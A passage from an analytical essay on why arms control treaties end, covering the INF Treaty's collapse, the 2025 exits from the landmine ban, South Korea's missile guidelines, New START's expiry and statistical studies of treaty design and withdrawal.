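An exchange of inspections might still have been worth trying. Putin suggested one in October 2020, according to Liang (2025) in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. Americans would have checked Kaliningrad, Russia's territory between Poland and Lithuania, for 9M729 missiles, and Russians would have inspected the missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. By January 2022 the United States was willing to discuss such measures and new limits on deployment, but it broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine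 the following month.

Extending the ban to China was much less likely to work. In 1987 the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but in return the United States withdrew missiles from Western Europe that could strike Soviet territory. The United States had no such missiles in Asia to trade, and the ban did not cover those on its ships and aircraft. China would have had to give up most of its missile force to join, while the United States would have made no new concessions.

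The two parties could instead have amended the treaty to allow a limited number of missiles in Asia, or added a clause raising their limit as China built more. Inspectors would then have had to count mobile missiles and make sure they stayed in Asia, a problem the negotiators had avoided by banning the missiles entirely. A total ban is easy to check because it has no exceptions, but this also makes it hard to adjust when a country outside the treaty builds the banned weapon.

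### How quickly the missiles returned

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 launcher on land. It could do this so quickly because the missile and launcher were already in use at sea. The test made Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania easier to understand, though it did not prove that those launchers could have done the same. The US Army had designed its new Precision Strike Missile to fly no more than 499 kilometres, but in October 2021 it tested the missile beyond that distance.

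| Step | Date | Time since the treaty ended |
|---|---|---|
| The United States tests a ground-launched Tomahawk | August 2019 | 16 days |
| The United States tests the Precision Strike Missile beyond 499 km | October 2021 | 2 years 2 months |
| The US Army takes Tomahawk launchers to the Philippines | April 2024 | 4 years 8 months |
| Russia fires an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine | November 2024 | 5 years 3 months |
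| Japan's government says an American launcher will stay on Okinawa indefinitely | September 2026 | 7 years 1 month |

Deployment took longer than testing, partly because the United States needed other countries to host its missiles. Russia could use its own territory and had started earlier, and by 2019 it reportedly had four battalions of the 9M729. That year Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

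In April 2024 the US Army took Typhon, a mobile Tomahawk launcher based on the Mk-41, to an exercise in the Philippines. That summer Washington announced "episodic deployments" of long-range weapons in Germany, and Putin threatened to drop his moratorium, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025). Russia dropped it on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry said that the conditions for maintaining the moratorium "have disappeared", as quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short intermediate range missiles*.

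That reasoning did not fit well with the 2019 promise, which applied region by region. The US Army had so far taken Typhon only to Asia and Australia, and the deployment to Germany had not begun, though the US Navy had briefly taken a related launcher to a Danish island in 2023. Russia had already fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and Putin announced its mass production three days before the moratorium ended.

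*Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) describes the Oreshnik as the first two stages of a long-range missile with a new payload, which can include up to six nuclear warheads. Its range is probably about 3,500 kilometres. The American government says Russia developed it from an earlier missile, the RS-26, which had exploited a gap in the INF Treaty. A ballistic missile that had flown even once beyond 5,500 kilometres generally counted as a long-range missile, outside the ban. Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012 and then made two flights of about 2,050 kilometres. American senators worried about this gap in 1988, and Reagan's officials admitted it existed.

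Belarus, a Soviet successor state that the treaty had also covered, now hosts the Oreshnik missile. Units of a brigade equipped with it were there by September 2026, according to Ukraine's intelligence chief, quoted in *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (Murdoch, 2026). *В Белоруссии рассказали, что защищает "Орешник"* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, also describes the missile as stationed in Belarus.

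In Asia, American deployments have become less temporary. The United States brought Typhon to Japan for exercises in 2025, over Chinese objections (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). In February 2026 it said it would send more launchers to the Philippines (Gomez, 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm*). That September, Japanese officials said a Typhon would stay in storage at Kadena Air Base on Okinawa after an exercise. According to *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher* (DeCamp, 2026), the town of Kadena demanded that the officials withdraw the plan. *Остров невывезения* (Sevriuk and Fenin, 2026) reports that Russia is planning military countermeasures to the launchers in Japan.

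The American missiles planned for Europe have not arrived. Trump's decision to withdraw troops from Germany effectively shelved the 2024 plan, which Germany's defence minister had seen as a stopgap until Europeans could build their own missiles. The defence ministry could not say whether a joint European programme would deliver anything before 2030 (Höller, *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown* (2026)). In July 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany would buy its own Tomahawks, and German officials said the purchase would include Typhon launchers (Defense News, *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026)). The first missile may not reach Germany until 2031, two years later than planned, according to internal documents described in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent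 on US Arms Production* (2026).

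## Other treaties under the same pressures

The ABM and INF treaties both ended after the United States used their supreme-interests clauses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have much the same clause, with three months' notice instead of six, and almost no country has left either, so the clause alone does not explain why the ABM and INF treaties ended. Studying only failed treaties can show how restraints end, but not which features caused the failure, because treaties that survived may share those features.

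Some comparisons hold more factors constant. Researchers can compare countries that face different threats under the same treaty, or compare the restraints that one frightened country drops with those it keeps.

### The landmine ban and Russia's neighbours

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. According to the text published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), the convention has no end date, and Article 19 forbids reservations, so its terms are the same for every member. Any member that leaves must give six months' notice and a "full explanation" of its reasons. The wartime rule that kept Ukraine from leaving also applies to every member.

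Russia, China and the United States had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but by 2025 it had 166 members, and none had ever left. Then, within two months, five countries gave notice that they would leave. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest exit from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

| Country | Border with Russia | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
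| Estonia | Mainland Russia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Mainland Russia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Kaliningrad | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mainland Russia | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Kaliningrad | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five cited worsening regional security as the reason. In March 2025 the Polish and Baltic defence ministers jointly recommended leaving so that their forces would have "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). Estonia's formal notice, in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), described Russia's war against Ukraine as an existential threat to neighbouring states. Estonia also argued that mines could do much to slow an invasion when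 combined with other weapons. Finland's notice, in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), did not name Russia but referred to being ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare".

Before the exits, eight members had a land border with Russia. Five left, Ukraine suspended the convention, and Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally, stayed. None of the other 158 members left. Lebanon joined, bringing the total to 162 by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Every member had the same text, so differences in drafting cannot explain who left. Fear of a Russian invasion explains it well, though the five also had long, mostly flat frontiers to defend, and Finland and Poland had joined more than a decade after the convention took effect.

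Norway is the most informative exception. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Gwladys Fouche of Reuters that weakening the ban would reduce the stigma attached to mines and make it easier for warring groups elsewhere to use them. In a statement to other members, Norway (2025) said that it shared its neighbours' security concerns, and that disarmament conventions do not apply only in peacetime. Norway appears to have been sincere, but it was also giving up less by staying in the treaty than Finland would have. Eide said that Norway had very advanced weapons and did not need mines. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, while Finland's is 1,340 kilometres long, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland’s lawmakers vote to leave land mine treaty; boosts defenses against Russia*.

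Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty while it was being invaded. In Norwegian People's Aid's *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty amid war and invasion*, the charity's secretary general, Raymond Johansen, argues that Lebanon knows from experience that mines do not stop invasions. The country has also spent decades clearing mines left by earlier wars. Estonia's government, by contrast, believes mines can help stop an invasion. A threat gives a government reason to drop a limit only if the government thinks the forbidden weapon would be useful against that threat.

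### The rule against leaving in wartime

The drafters wanted the ban to hold during wars, when armies are most tempted to lay mines. The rule that delays withdrawal may also have encouraged Russia's neighbours to leave early. Delval and Rogers (2026) argue in *Legality and Reality* that the five countries saw Ukraine's legal difficulty and left while they still could.

Under an ordinary six-month withdrawal clause, a government can wait to see whether war comes, give notice on the first day of fighting, and go without the weapon for six months. Under the Ottawa Convention, it must go without mines for the whole war unless it gave notice at least six months before the war began. In a four-year war, that means four years without mines instead of six months. A government that thinks war unlikely may therefore leave now, even if it would have waited under the ordinary clause.

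The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because it was in the text when the five joined, and they stayed for three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In those years they saw how effective mines could be, as when dense Russian minefields helped blunt Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which Delval and Rogers describe. Europe's growing doubts about American protection could also help explain the timing, though neither Estonia nor Finland mentioned them in its notice.

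The rule did not stop Ukraine from using mines either. The United States announced in late 2024 that it would supply some, and Landmine Monitor, an annual report published by campaigners, found that Ukraine had been using them. The other members rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. Robert Kolb, writing for the Lieber Institute, considers one more possible defence of it, that a state entitled to leave a treaty must also be entitled to take the milder step of suspending it. He replies that the suspension would then have to wait until the end of the war, as a withdrawal would. He also worries that Ukraine's position will discourage other states from joining treaties of this kind.

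The five members that left faced only minor diplomatic consequences. In December 2025 the remaining members expressed "regret", and New Zealand complained on behalf of several countries that the wording was too weak. The five say they will still observe the general laws of war. The Baltic states plan a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep, where they would lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting began. Finland, Lithuania and Poland intend to manufacture mines again.

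The United States dropped a self-imposed limit on mines without a notice period or a vote. Joe Biden's administration had restricted their use to the Korean peninsula in 2022. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded that policy in a memo on 2 December 2025.

### South Korea's missile guidelines

South Korea tested its first ballistic missile in September 1978 and wanted American technology to build better ones. In 1979 it got help in exchange for agreeing not to build any ballistic missile with a range above 180 kilometres or a payload above 500 kilograms, according to Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021). According to Yang's *South Korea Regains Missile Sovereignty... 'Monster Missile' Emerges*, Washington was worried about an arms race in north-east Asia. Over the next 42 years the two allies loosened the limits four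 times and then abolished them.

| Date | New limit | What North Korea had done |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | 300 km, 500 kg | Launched a rocket over Japan in August 1998 |
| October 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg, or heavier payloads over shorter distances | Sank the corvette *Cheonan* and shelled Yeonpyeong Island in 2010; launched an Unha-3 rocket in April 2012 |
| November 2017 | 800 km with any payload | Tested missiles at a record rate and carried out its sixth nuclear test that September |
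| July 2020 | South Korea may use solid fuel in space rockets | No single event |
| May 2021 | None | No single event |

The first and last changes to South Korea's missile limits match changes in the threat least closely. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) links the 2001 change to South Korea's entry into the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports. The regime's thresholds were a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms. North Korea's 1998 launch probably made South Korea more eager to raise its limit, but the new limit came from the regime's export rules.

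Korea Economic Institute's *Domestic Goals Override Foreign Policy Headwinds* links the 2012 change to the sinking and the shelling, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) links it to the rocket launch. Both explanations are plausible, since missiles with a range of 800 kilometres could hit targets anywhere in North Korea. Talks on the limits resumed in August 2017, before the sixth nuclear test, so the test can at most have hastened a change already under discussion.

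By 2021 the North Korean threat was large but not new. Kim (2021), in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*, describes the end of the guidelines as something Seoul had long wanted and expects it to make the alliance less unequal. The limits had loosened in response to particular threats, but their end had as much to do with status.

Loosening the limits in steps let South Korea respond to North Korea without breaking its promise, and the United States kept some control each time. South Korean ballistic missiles stayed within 300 kilometres until 2012. The guidelines limited South Korea's reach less than this suggests, because they were much looser on cruise missiles, and South Korea built longer-range ones in the meantime. The steps also had no obvious stopping point, since North Korea was not part of the agreement and kept giving South Korea reasons to loosen the limits further.

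The United States and Russia tried for years to amend the ABM Treaty and failed, whereas the United States and South Korea revised their missile guidelines in a few rounds of talks. Washington and Seoul were allies, and longer-range South Korean missiles did not threaten the United States. Rivals would find it much harder to agree on each revision.

### Two bans that kept their members

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars all its members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to see two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it resumed the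 withdrawal and claimed that only one more day of notice was required. Finke observes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

No other member has left. One common explanation is that the United States protects many of the countries able to build a bomb. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew an army division. Washington made clear that the programme put the alliance at risk, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. The American guarantee gave South Korea less reason to want a bomb, and the United States could threaten to withdraw that guarantee if South Korea pursued one.

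The other usual explanation is inspections, which give each member some assurance that its neighbours are not secretly building a bomb. Finke suggests that governments accepted this intrusion because they believed so strongly that nuclear war would be intolerable. North Korea complicates the explanation, because the inspectors did their job and the country responded by moving to withdraw from the treaty. The treaty's record also looks better than it should because India, Israel and Pakistan, which wanted the bomb badly enough to build it, never joined.

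The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and no member has ever withdrawn. The Soviet Union, one of its three founding sponsors, began greatly expanding its germ weapons programme within about two years of signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on infected meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

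Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. But Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. That lack of interest also helps explain why the United States stayed in the convention after accusing the Soviet Union in 1980 of violating it.

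The two treaties have similar exit clauses but very different verification, and both kept nearly all their members, so inspections do not seem necessary to keep states from leaving. Inspections matter for whether members comply, which membership counts do not measure. Iraq and Libya pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted the inspectors' work without leaving the treaty.

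### What frightened states chose to keep

Åland is a group of Finnish islands between Finland and Sweden. Britain, France and Russia banned fortifications there in 1856, after the Crimean War, and a 1921 convention also barred military forces in peacetime. Russia put troops on the islands in the First World War and Finland did so in the Second, but the ban came back into force after each war. Finland kept the islands demilitarised when it joined NATO in April 2023. Two years later, facing the same threat from Russia, it gave notice that it was leaving the Ottawa Convention.

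Finland probably treated the two limits differently because it stood to gain more from dropping one than the other. Threat perception cannot explain the difference. The 1921 convention allows Finland to defend the Åland Islands if someone attacks them, and Finnish forces on the mainland are close by. Sweden, on the other side of the islands, joined NATO in 2024. Permanent bases would strengthen the islands' defence somewhat, but Finland would have to reopen old agreements, including one with Moscow. Anti-personnel mines, by contrast, could help defend the whole land border, and the Ottawa Convention would have forbidden them even during an invasion.

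Ukraine and South Korea made similar choices.

| Country | Limit it dropped | Limit it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Ban on landmines | Demilitarised Åland |
| Ukraine | Ban on landmines (suspended) | Ban on acquiring nuclear weapons |
| South Korea | Limits on ballistic missiles | Ban on acquiring nuclear weapons |

Ukraine dropped its limits on mines but not on nuclear weapons, although a nuclear weapon would deter Russia far better than a minefield. Mines were cheap and available immediately, while a bomb would have taken years, and trying to build one would have endangered the Western aid on which Ukraine's army depended. This fits the idea that states drop limits on the most valuable weapons, if a weapon's value is what it would add soon minus what the country would lose by getting it, as seems to be the case.

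States with security guarantees can still object to limits on their weapons. All five countries that left the Ottawa Convention were in NATO, and South Korea was allied with the United States for as long as its missile guidelines lasted. A guarantee best replaces a weapon that the protector can use on the ally's behalf. American nuclear weapons can deter an attack on South Korea or Poland from a distance, but they can't slow an armoured column in the first days of an invasion, before allied troops arrive. Estonia wanted mines for that purpose. A guarantee also has to be believable. Ukraine received written assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia in 1994 when it gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia later invaded it.

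These comparisons involve few countries, and the limits differ in more than one way. But the comparisons at least rule out the simplest explanation, that a state abandons every limit it can once it is frightened enough.

### New START and the fixed end date

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect in February 2011 and was due to last ten years. The parties could extend it once, by up to five years, and did so in 2021, two days before it would have expired.

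By then the inspections had stopped. The two countries paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He blamed Western support for Ukraine, including help with Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases, and said that the British and French arsenals also had to be counted. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States stopped sharing most of its own data in response, so for the treaty's last three years each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to judge whether the other was staying within the limits.

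In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but they reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump then called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension, and his administration wanted China included. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that month that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This promise replaced a negotiated treaty, but Russia could revoke it at any time and no inspections backed it.

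China's growing nuclear arsenal gave the United States a reason not to renew New START. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2022 American policy review that expected the United States to face two major nuclear powers by 2030. The treaty's ceiling of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads was set when American planners were concerned mainly with Russia. Russia raised a similar objection about the British and French arsenals. Neither complaint arose from the treaty's end date, and Russia suspended the treaty three years before it was due to expire.

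A treaty's duration determines who has to act. A government that wants to leave a treaty of unlimited duration has to give notice and defend its decision, as Estonia and Finland did. New START's limits, by contrast, would lapse unless the United States and Russia agreed on something new, and they had already used the treaty's only extension. A replacement treaty would have needed approval from two-thirds of the US Senate.

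The Non-Proliferation Treaty once had a similar deadline. Its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. In 1995, with the Cold War over and South Africa's nuclear weapons recently dismantled, they extended it indefinitely. New START's deadline fell during a war in Europe and a Chinese nuclear build-up. The drafters of both treaties set these deadlines long in advance, without knowing what governments would fear when they arrived.

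## Statistical studies of treaty design and exit

Most writing on arms control deals with treaties that became famous or ended badly. Statistical studies also include obscure ones, so they can estimate how often states leave treaties and whether some designs make treaties last longer. They reveal much less about why states leave, because few of them measure what governments feared.

### How often states leave

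Vaynman's dataset contains about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. That is a small number for statistical analysis, and most studies of arms control use far fewer.

Much more data exists on treaties in general. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations. Only 191 of the agreements (3.5 per cent) had any withdrawals, with an average of about eight each. The withdrawal rate, adjusted for the growing number of ratifications, held steady or fell slightly over fifty years.

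These figures probably make arms treaties look more durable than they are. They cover subjects as different as labour standards and whaling, and they leave out two-party treaties such as the ABM Treaty, which end as soon as one party leaves. They also count only formal exits, so they miss most other forms of erosion.

Some of the withdrawals were bargaining moves. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined both. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002. A state that leaves an arms treaty to build a weapon will find it harder to return, because its rivals may have built the weapon too.

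### Exit clauses and notice periods

Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. According to Helfer, 60 per cent had a withdrawal clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found such clauses in nearly 90 per cent, so the overall share depends heavily on which treaties are sampled.

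"Security" is also a broad category that includes alliances, but Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, looked only at arms control and found withdrawal clauses in 20 of 35 agreements. The clauses were most common where the limits mattered most. Eight of the eleven agreements that covered only nuclear weapons had one, compared with one of the seven that covered only information sharing.

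Koremenos and Nau also suggested that long notice periods discourage free-riding, which means benefiting from an agreement without doing one's share. Peacock et al. (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, discuss this idea in relation to environmental treaties, many of which struggle to attract and keep members. If a state must keep cutting pollution for a year or more after giving notice, it gains less by leaving, and the other members have time to respond. The same reasoning applies to arms treaties when threats grow slowly. But if a state fears an attack within months, a long notice period gives it a reason to leave early, as the wartime rule in the landmine convention may have done.

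Helfer cites a 2005 study by Koremenos in which two-thirds of 146 randomly chosen treaties had end dates. Koremenos found that states were more likely to choose an end date, with the option to renegotiate, when they were very uncertain about the future. So if treaties with end dates turned out to have shorter lives, the cause might be that uncertainty rather than the end dates.

### What leads states to leave, and what it costs them

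A 2019 study of 493 intergovernmental organisations by the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when other states had already left. Nationalism at home was not the main driver. These findings fit the cluster of withdrawals from the landmine treaty in 2025. But most of the organisations studied do not limit weapons, and a difference in foreign policy preferences is not a measure of perceived threat.

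Leaving can also harm relations with the remaining members, who respond more to prominent withdrawals than to obscure ones. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's agreement on the legal status of allied forces. Its allies had known it intended to leave, but they still reacted angrily and tried to punish it. The countries that left the landmine convention faced a much milder reaction, perhaps because many of the remaining members shared their fear of Russia.

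### Do broad agreements last longer?

Nelson assembled 43 arms control negotiations held between 1945 and 2010, of which 35 produced an agreement. She argues that negotiators often concentrate on the worst case and settle for a ceiling on one kind of weapon. Such deals are simple to negotiate, but they leave states uncertain about other possible threats. In her view, agreements last longer if they have a broader scope and continue to provide information through inspections, data exchanges and advance notice of military exercises. Diplomats call these confidence- and security-building measures.

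To test this, Nelson scored each agreement from 0 to 7, with one point each for being broad and for including verification, data exchange, review conferences, a system of warnings, lines of communication and any other confidence-building measure. She then compared how often states withdrew from agreements at each score. Withdrawal became less likely once the score passed 3, and fell to zero for the broadest agreements.

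But only three agreements scored 6 or 7. If each had a one-in-five chance of losing a member, all three would still keep their members about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The only agreement with a perfect score, from the Stockholm conference of 1986, mainly required European states to announce large military exercises and let others observe them. It did not limit what anyone could build, so a frightened government had little to gain by leaving.

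Nelson also sorted most of the agreements by what the negotiators had set out to achieve.

| Aim of the negotiations | Agreements | Permanent | With a withdrawal clause | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control only | 11 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Conventional arms control only | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 (no data on the third) |
| Transparency only | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Arms control and transparency | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

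States violated only one of the seven agreements in the last row, which combined arms control with transparency, but this is weak evidence about whether inspections make limits more durable. Nelson acknowledges that the combined category leaves out agreements whose verification rules were not among the negotiators' original aims. Her main example of weapons limits backed by inspections, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), is in the "conventional only" row.

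Adding transparency measures did not seem to make negotiations longer or less likely to succeed. About three-quarters of the negotiations ended within four years, whatever their subject. But Nelson warns that governments may not bother to discuss inspections until they have agreed on limits. If so, talks that failed early would never have reached the subject, making inspections seem easier to negotiate than they are.

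### What happened to the CFE Treaty

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990. It capped each alliance's tanks (at 20,000), armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, so that neither could launch a large surprise attack. Members exchanged detailed data every year and inspected each other's forces.

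The limits had problems from the beginning. In the weeks before the signing, Western governments discovered that the Soviet general staff had moved almost 80,000 pieces of equipment out of the treaty area, which spared it from destroying them. This did not break the treaty, but the Soviet Union lost much of the trust it had built up. The Warsaw Pact, one of the two alliances whose forces the treaty balanced, then dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect.

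Members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe adapted some of its terms. In 1996 they allowed Russia and Ukraine more forces on the treaty area's northern and southern edges, and in 1999 they signed a revised treaty with a ceiling for each country instead of each alliance. NATO members refused to ratify the revision until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Russia objected that they were tying arms control to a separate dispute.

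The Soviet Union's former allies in the treaty all joined NATO, as did Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the treaty did not cover. Russia stopped implementing the treaty in December 2007. In 2010 American officials proposed a new version, but Russia replied that limits on the same five types of equipment did not account for precision-guided weapons or how fast forces could move. Russia also wanted more information about naval movements, which NATO would not provide.

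Nelson calls Russia's 2007 move a withdrawal, although it was legally a suspension. She nevertheless judges the treaty "remarkably successful" because the other members kept exchanging information after the limits had lost most of their military purpose. In 2011 the United States and its allies stopped carrying out some of their obligations towards Russia. Russia completed its formal withdrawal on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members in the treaty would suspend it for as long as necessary.

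The treaty's history partly supports Nelson's theory. The inspections probably gave members a reason to keep an outdated treaty, and Russia waited sixteen years between suspending it and leaving. But the other members most wanted to watch Russia's forces, and the inspections were not enough to keep Russia in the treaty. The treaty's breadth did not help members revise it either, because NATO used ratification to press Russia over its troops in Georgia and Moldova. A government that would have accepted the new ceilings alone had to settle that dispute first.

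In 2013, Nelson counted 24 of the 35 agreements as still in force. Four of those, including the CFE Treaty, have since ended or lost at least one major member. All four relied on inspections or observation flights for at least part of the time they were in force.

| Agreement | What happened after 2013 |
|---|---|
| INF Treaty | The United States withdrew, and it ended in August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 |
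| CFE Treaty | Russia left in November 2023, and NATO members suspended it |
| New START | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

These losses weaken the case that information-sharing prevents withdrawal, but they do not show that it causes withdrawal. All four treaties depended on relations between Russia and the West, which became much worse over the same period.

### Dispute bodies and missing inspectors

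Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, studied 29 agreements that she counted as having taken effect. She used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of yes-or-no features shared by cases with the same outcome. The outcome was a long life, defined as more than 24 years, and the features were a body for settling disputes, verification, at least one nuclear-armed member, and a promise to transfer technology or equipment.

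Budlong concludes that having a nuclear-armed member was necessary for an agreement to last long, while either a dispute body or a lack of verification was sufficient but not necessary. Fourteen agreements had dispute bodies and seventeen had no verification. She suggests that an intermediate level of verification may be ideal, because very detailed inspection rules can create disputes over minor violations, while an agreement with no checks may give its members too little confidence. She does not claim that verification shortens an agreement's life.

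The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, are two of the long-lived agreements without verification. Both are voluntary and had lasted more than 45 years by 2021. Their members mostly want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, so they have less reason to inspect each other than two rivals limiting their missiles would. Their survival therefore gives little reason to think that a missile treaty would last longer without inspectors.

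The finding on dispute bodies has a similar weakness. Every American–Russian agreement in the sample has a dispute body, and most of the agreements with verification are also between those two countries. Eight of the twelve verified agreements have a dispute body, so it is hard to conclude that dispute bodies prolong agreements while verification shortens them. The data also record only whether a body exists, not whether anyone uses it. The INF Treaty's dispute body existed throughout the treaty's life but did not meet between 2000 and 2016.

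A more basic problem is that Budlong's measure of long life mostly separates old agreements from young ones. All seven agreements that counted as short began in 1997 or later, so none could have lasted more than 24 years by 2021. She kept them because every other agreement in the sample counted as long, so dropping them would have left no comparison group.

The sorting also depends on some generous coding. Budlong counted an agreement as still in force if another replaced it, so the SALT I limits on offensive missiles, which were meant to last five years, counted as long-lasting. She coded a comprehensive nuclear test ban as in force since 1997, although no such treaty has taken effect. She acknowledges the small sample and the crude yes-or-no categories, and recommends tracking each agreement's risk of ending over time, which would at least avoid treating a young treaty as a failed one.

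### Why verification can look harmful or helpful

Nelson's results favour verification, while Budlong's seem to count against it. Both patterns could appear even if verification had no effect, because states do not choose it at random.

Vaynman argues that suspicious states demand the most monitoring. If so, the verified treaties are also the ones most likely to collapse, and verification can look harmful even when it helps, as in the invented example in the first chapter.

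Better relations can also make inspections possible. By the time negotiators finished the CFE Treaty, Western experts thought a surprise Soviet attack unlikely, and Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted much more openness than earlier Soviet leaders. A treaty signed at such a moment is likely to have both good inspections and a peaceful first decade, so verification will look helpful. When relations worsen, the inspections and the limits may end together.

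Researchers could separate these effects if something unrelated to the threat determined which treaties had inspectors. The pandemic came close to this in March 2020, when it stopped New START inspections. Russia suspended the treaty three years later, but it had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, so the timing does not show how much the lack of inspections contributed. Researchers could also measure how much each government feared the others before it signed, then compare only treaties that began with similar levels of fear.

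### Small samples and long lives

Even a well-designed comparison would have too few cases. Suppose that dispute bodies halve the chance that an agreement collapses within 25 years, from 40 to 20 per cent. In a sample the size of Budlong's, about three of the fourteen agreements with such a body would collapse, and six of the fifteen without one. The difference would be only three treaties, and two debatable coding decisions could remove most of it. If all of Vaynman's agreements were split evenly between the two groups, about 22 and 45 would collapse, a difference that would be much harder to explain away.

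A larger sample would not make how long an agreement lasts a better measure of its success. Budlong reasonably defends the measure as a sign that members still find an agreement useful, but a state can find an agreement useful while violating it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention when it ran a huge secret weapons programme. In Nelson's data, states had violated 12 of the 35 agreements, and most of the 35 were still in force.

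An agreement can also be short-lived because it succeeded. The Lisbon Protocol of 1992 committed Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to giving up the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. All three had sent the weapons to Russia by 1996, so the agreement achieved its main purpose within four years. A study that scored agreements only by how long they lasted would rank it below the Biological Weapons Convention.

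The studies suggest that formal withdrawal from multilateral treaties is uncommon and that most members stay even when one leaves. They also suggest that governments tend to keep a way out of agreements that limit their most important weapons. Neither Nelson nor Budlong provides good evidence that adding inspectors or a dispute body would have saved any particular treaty.

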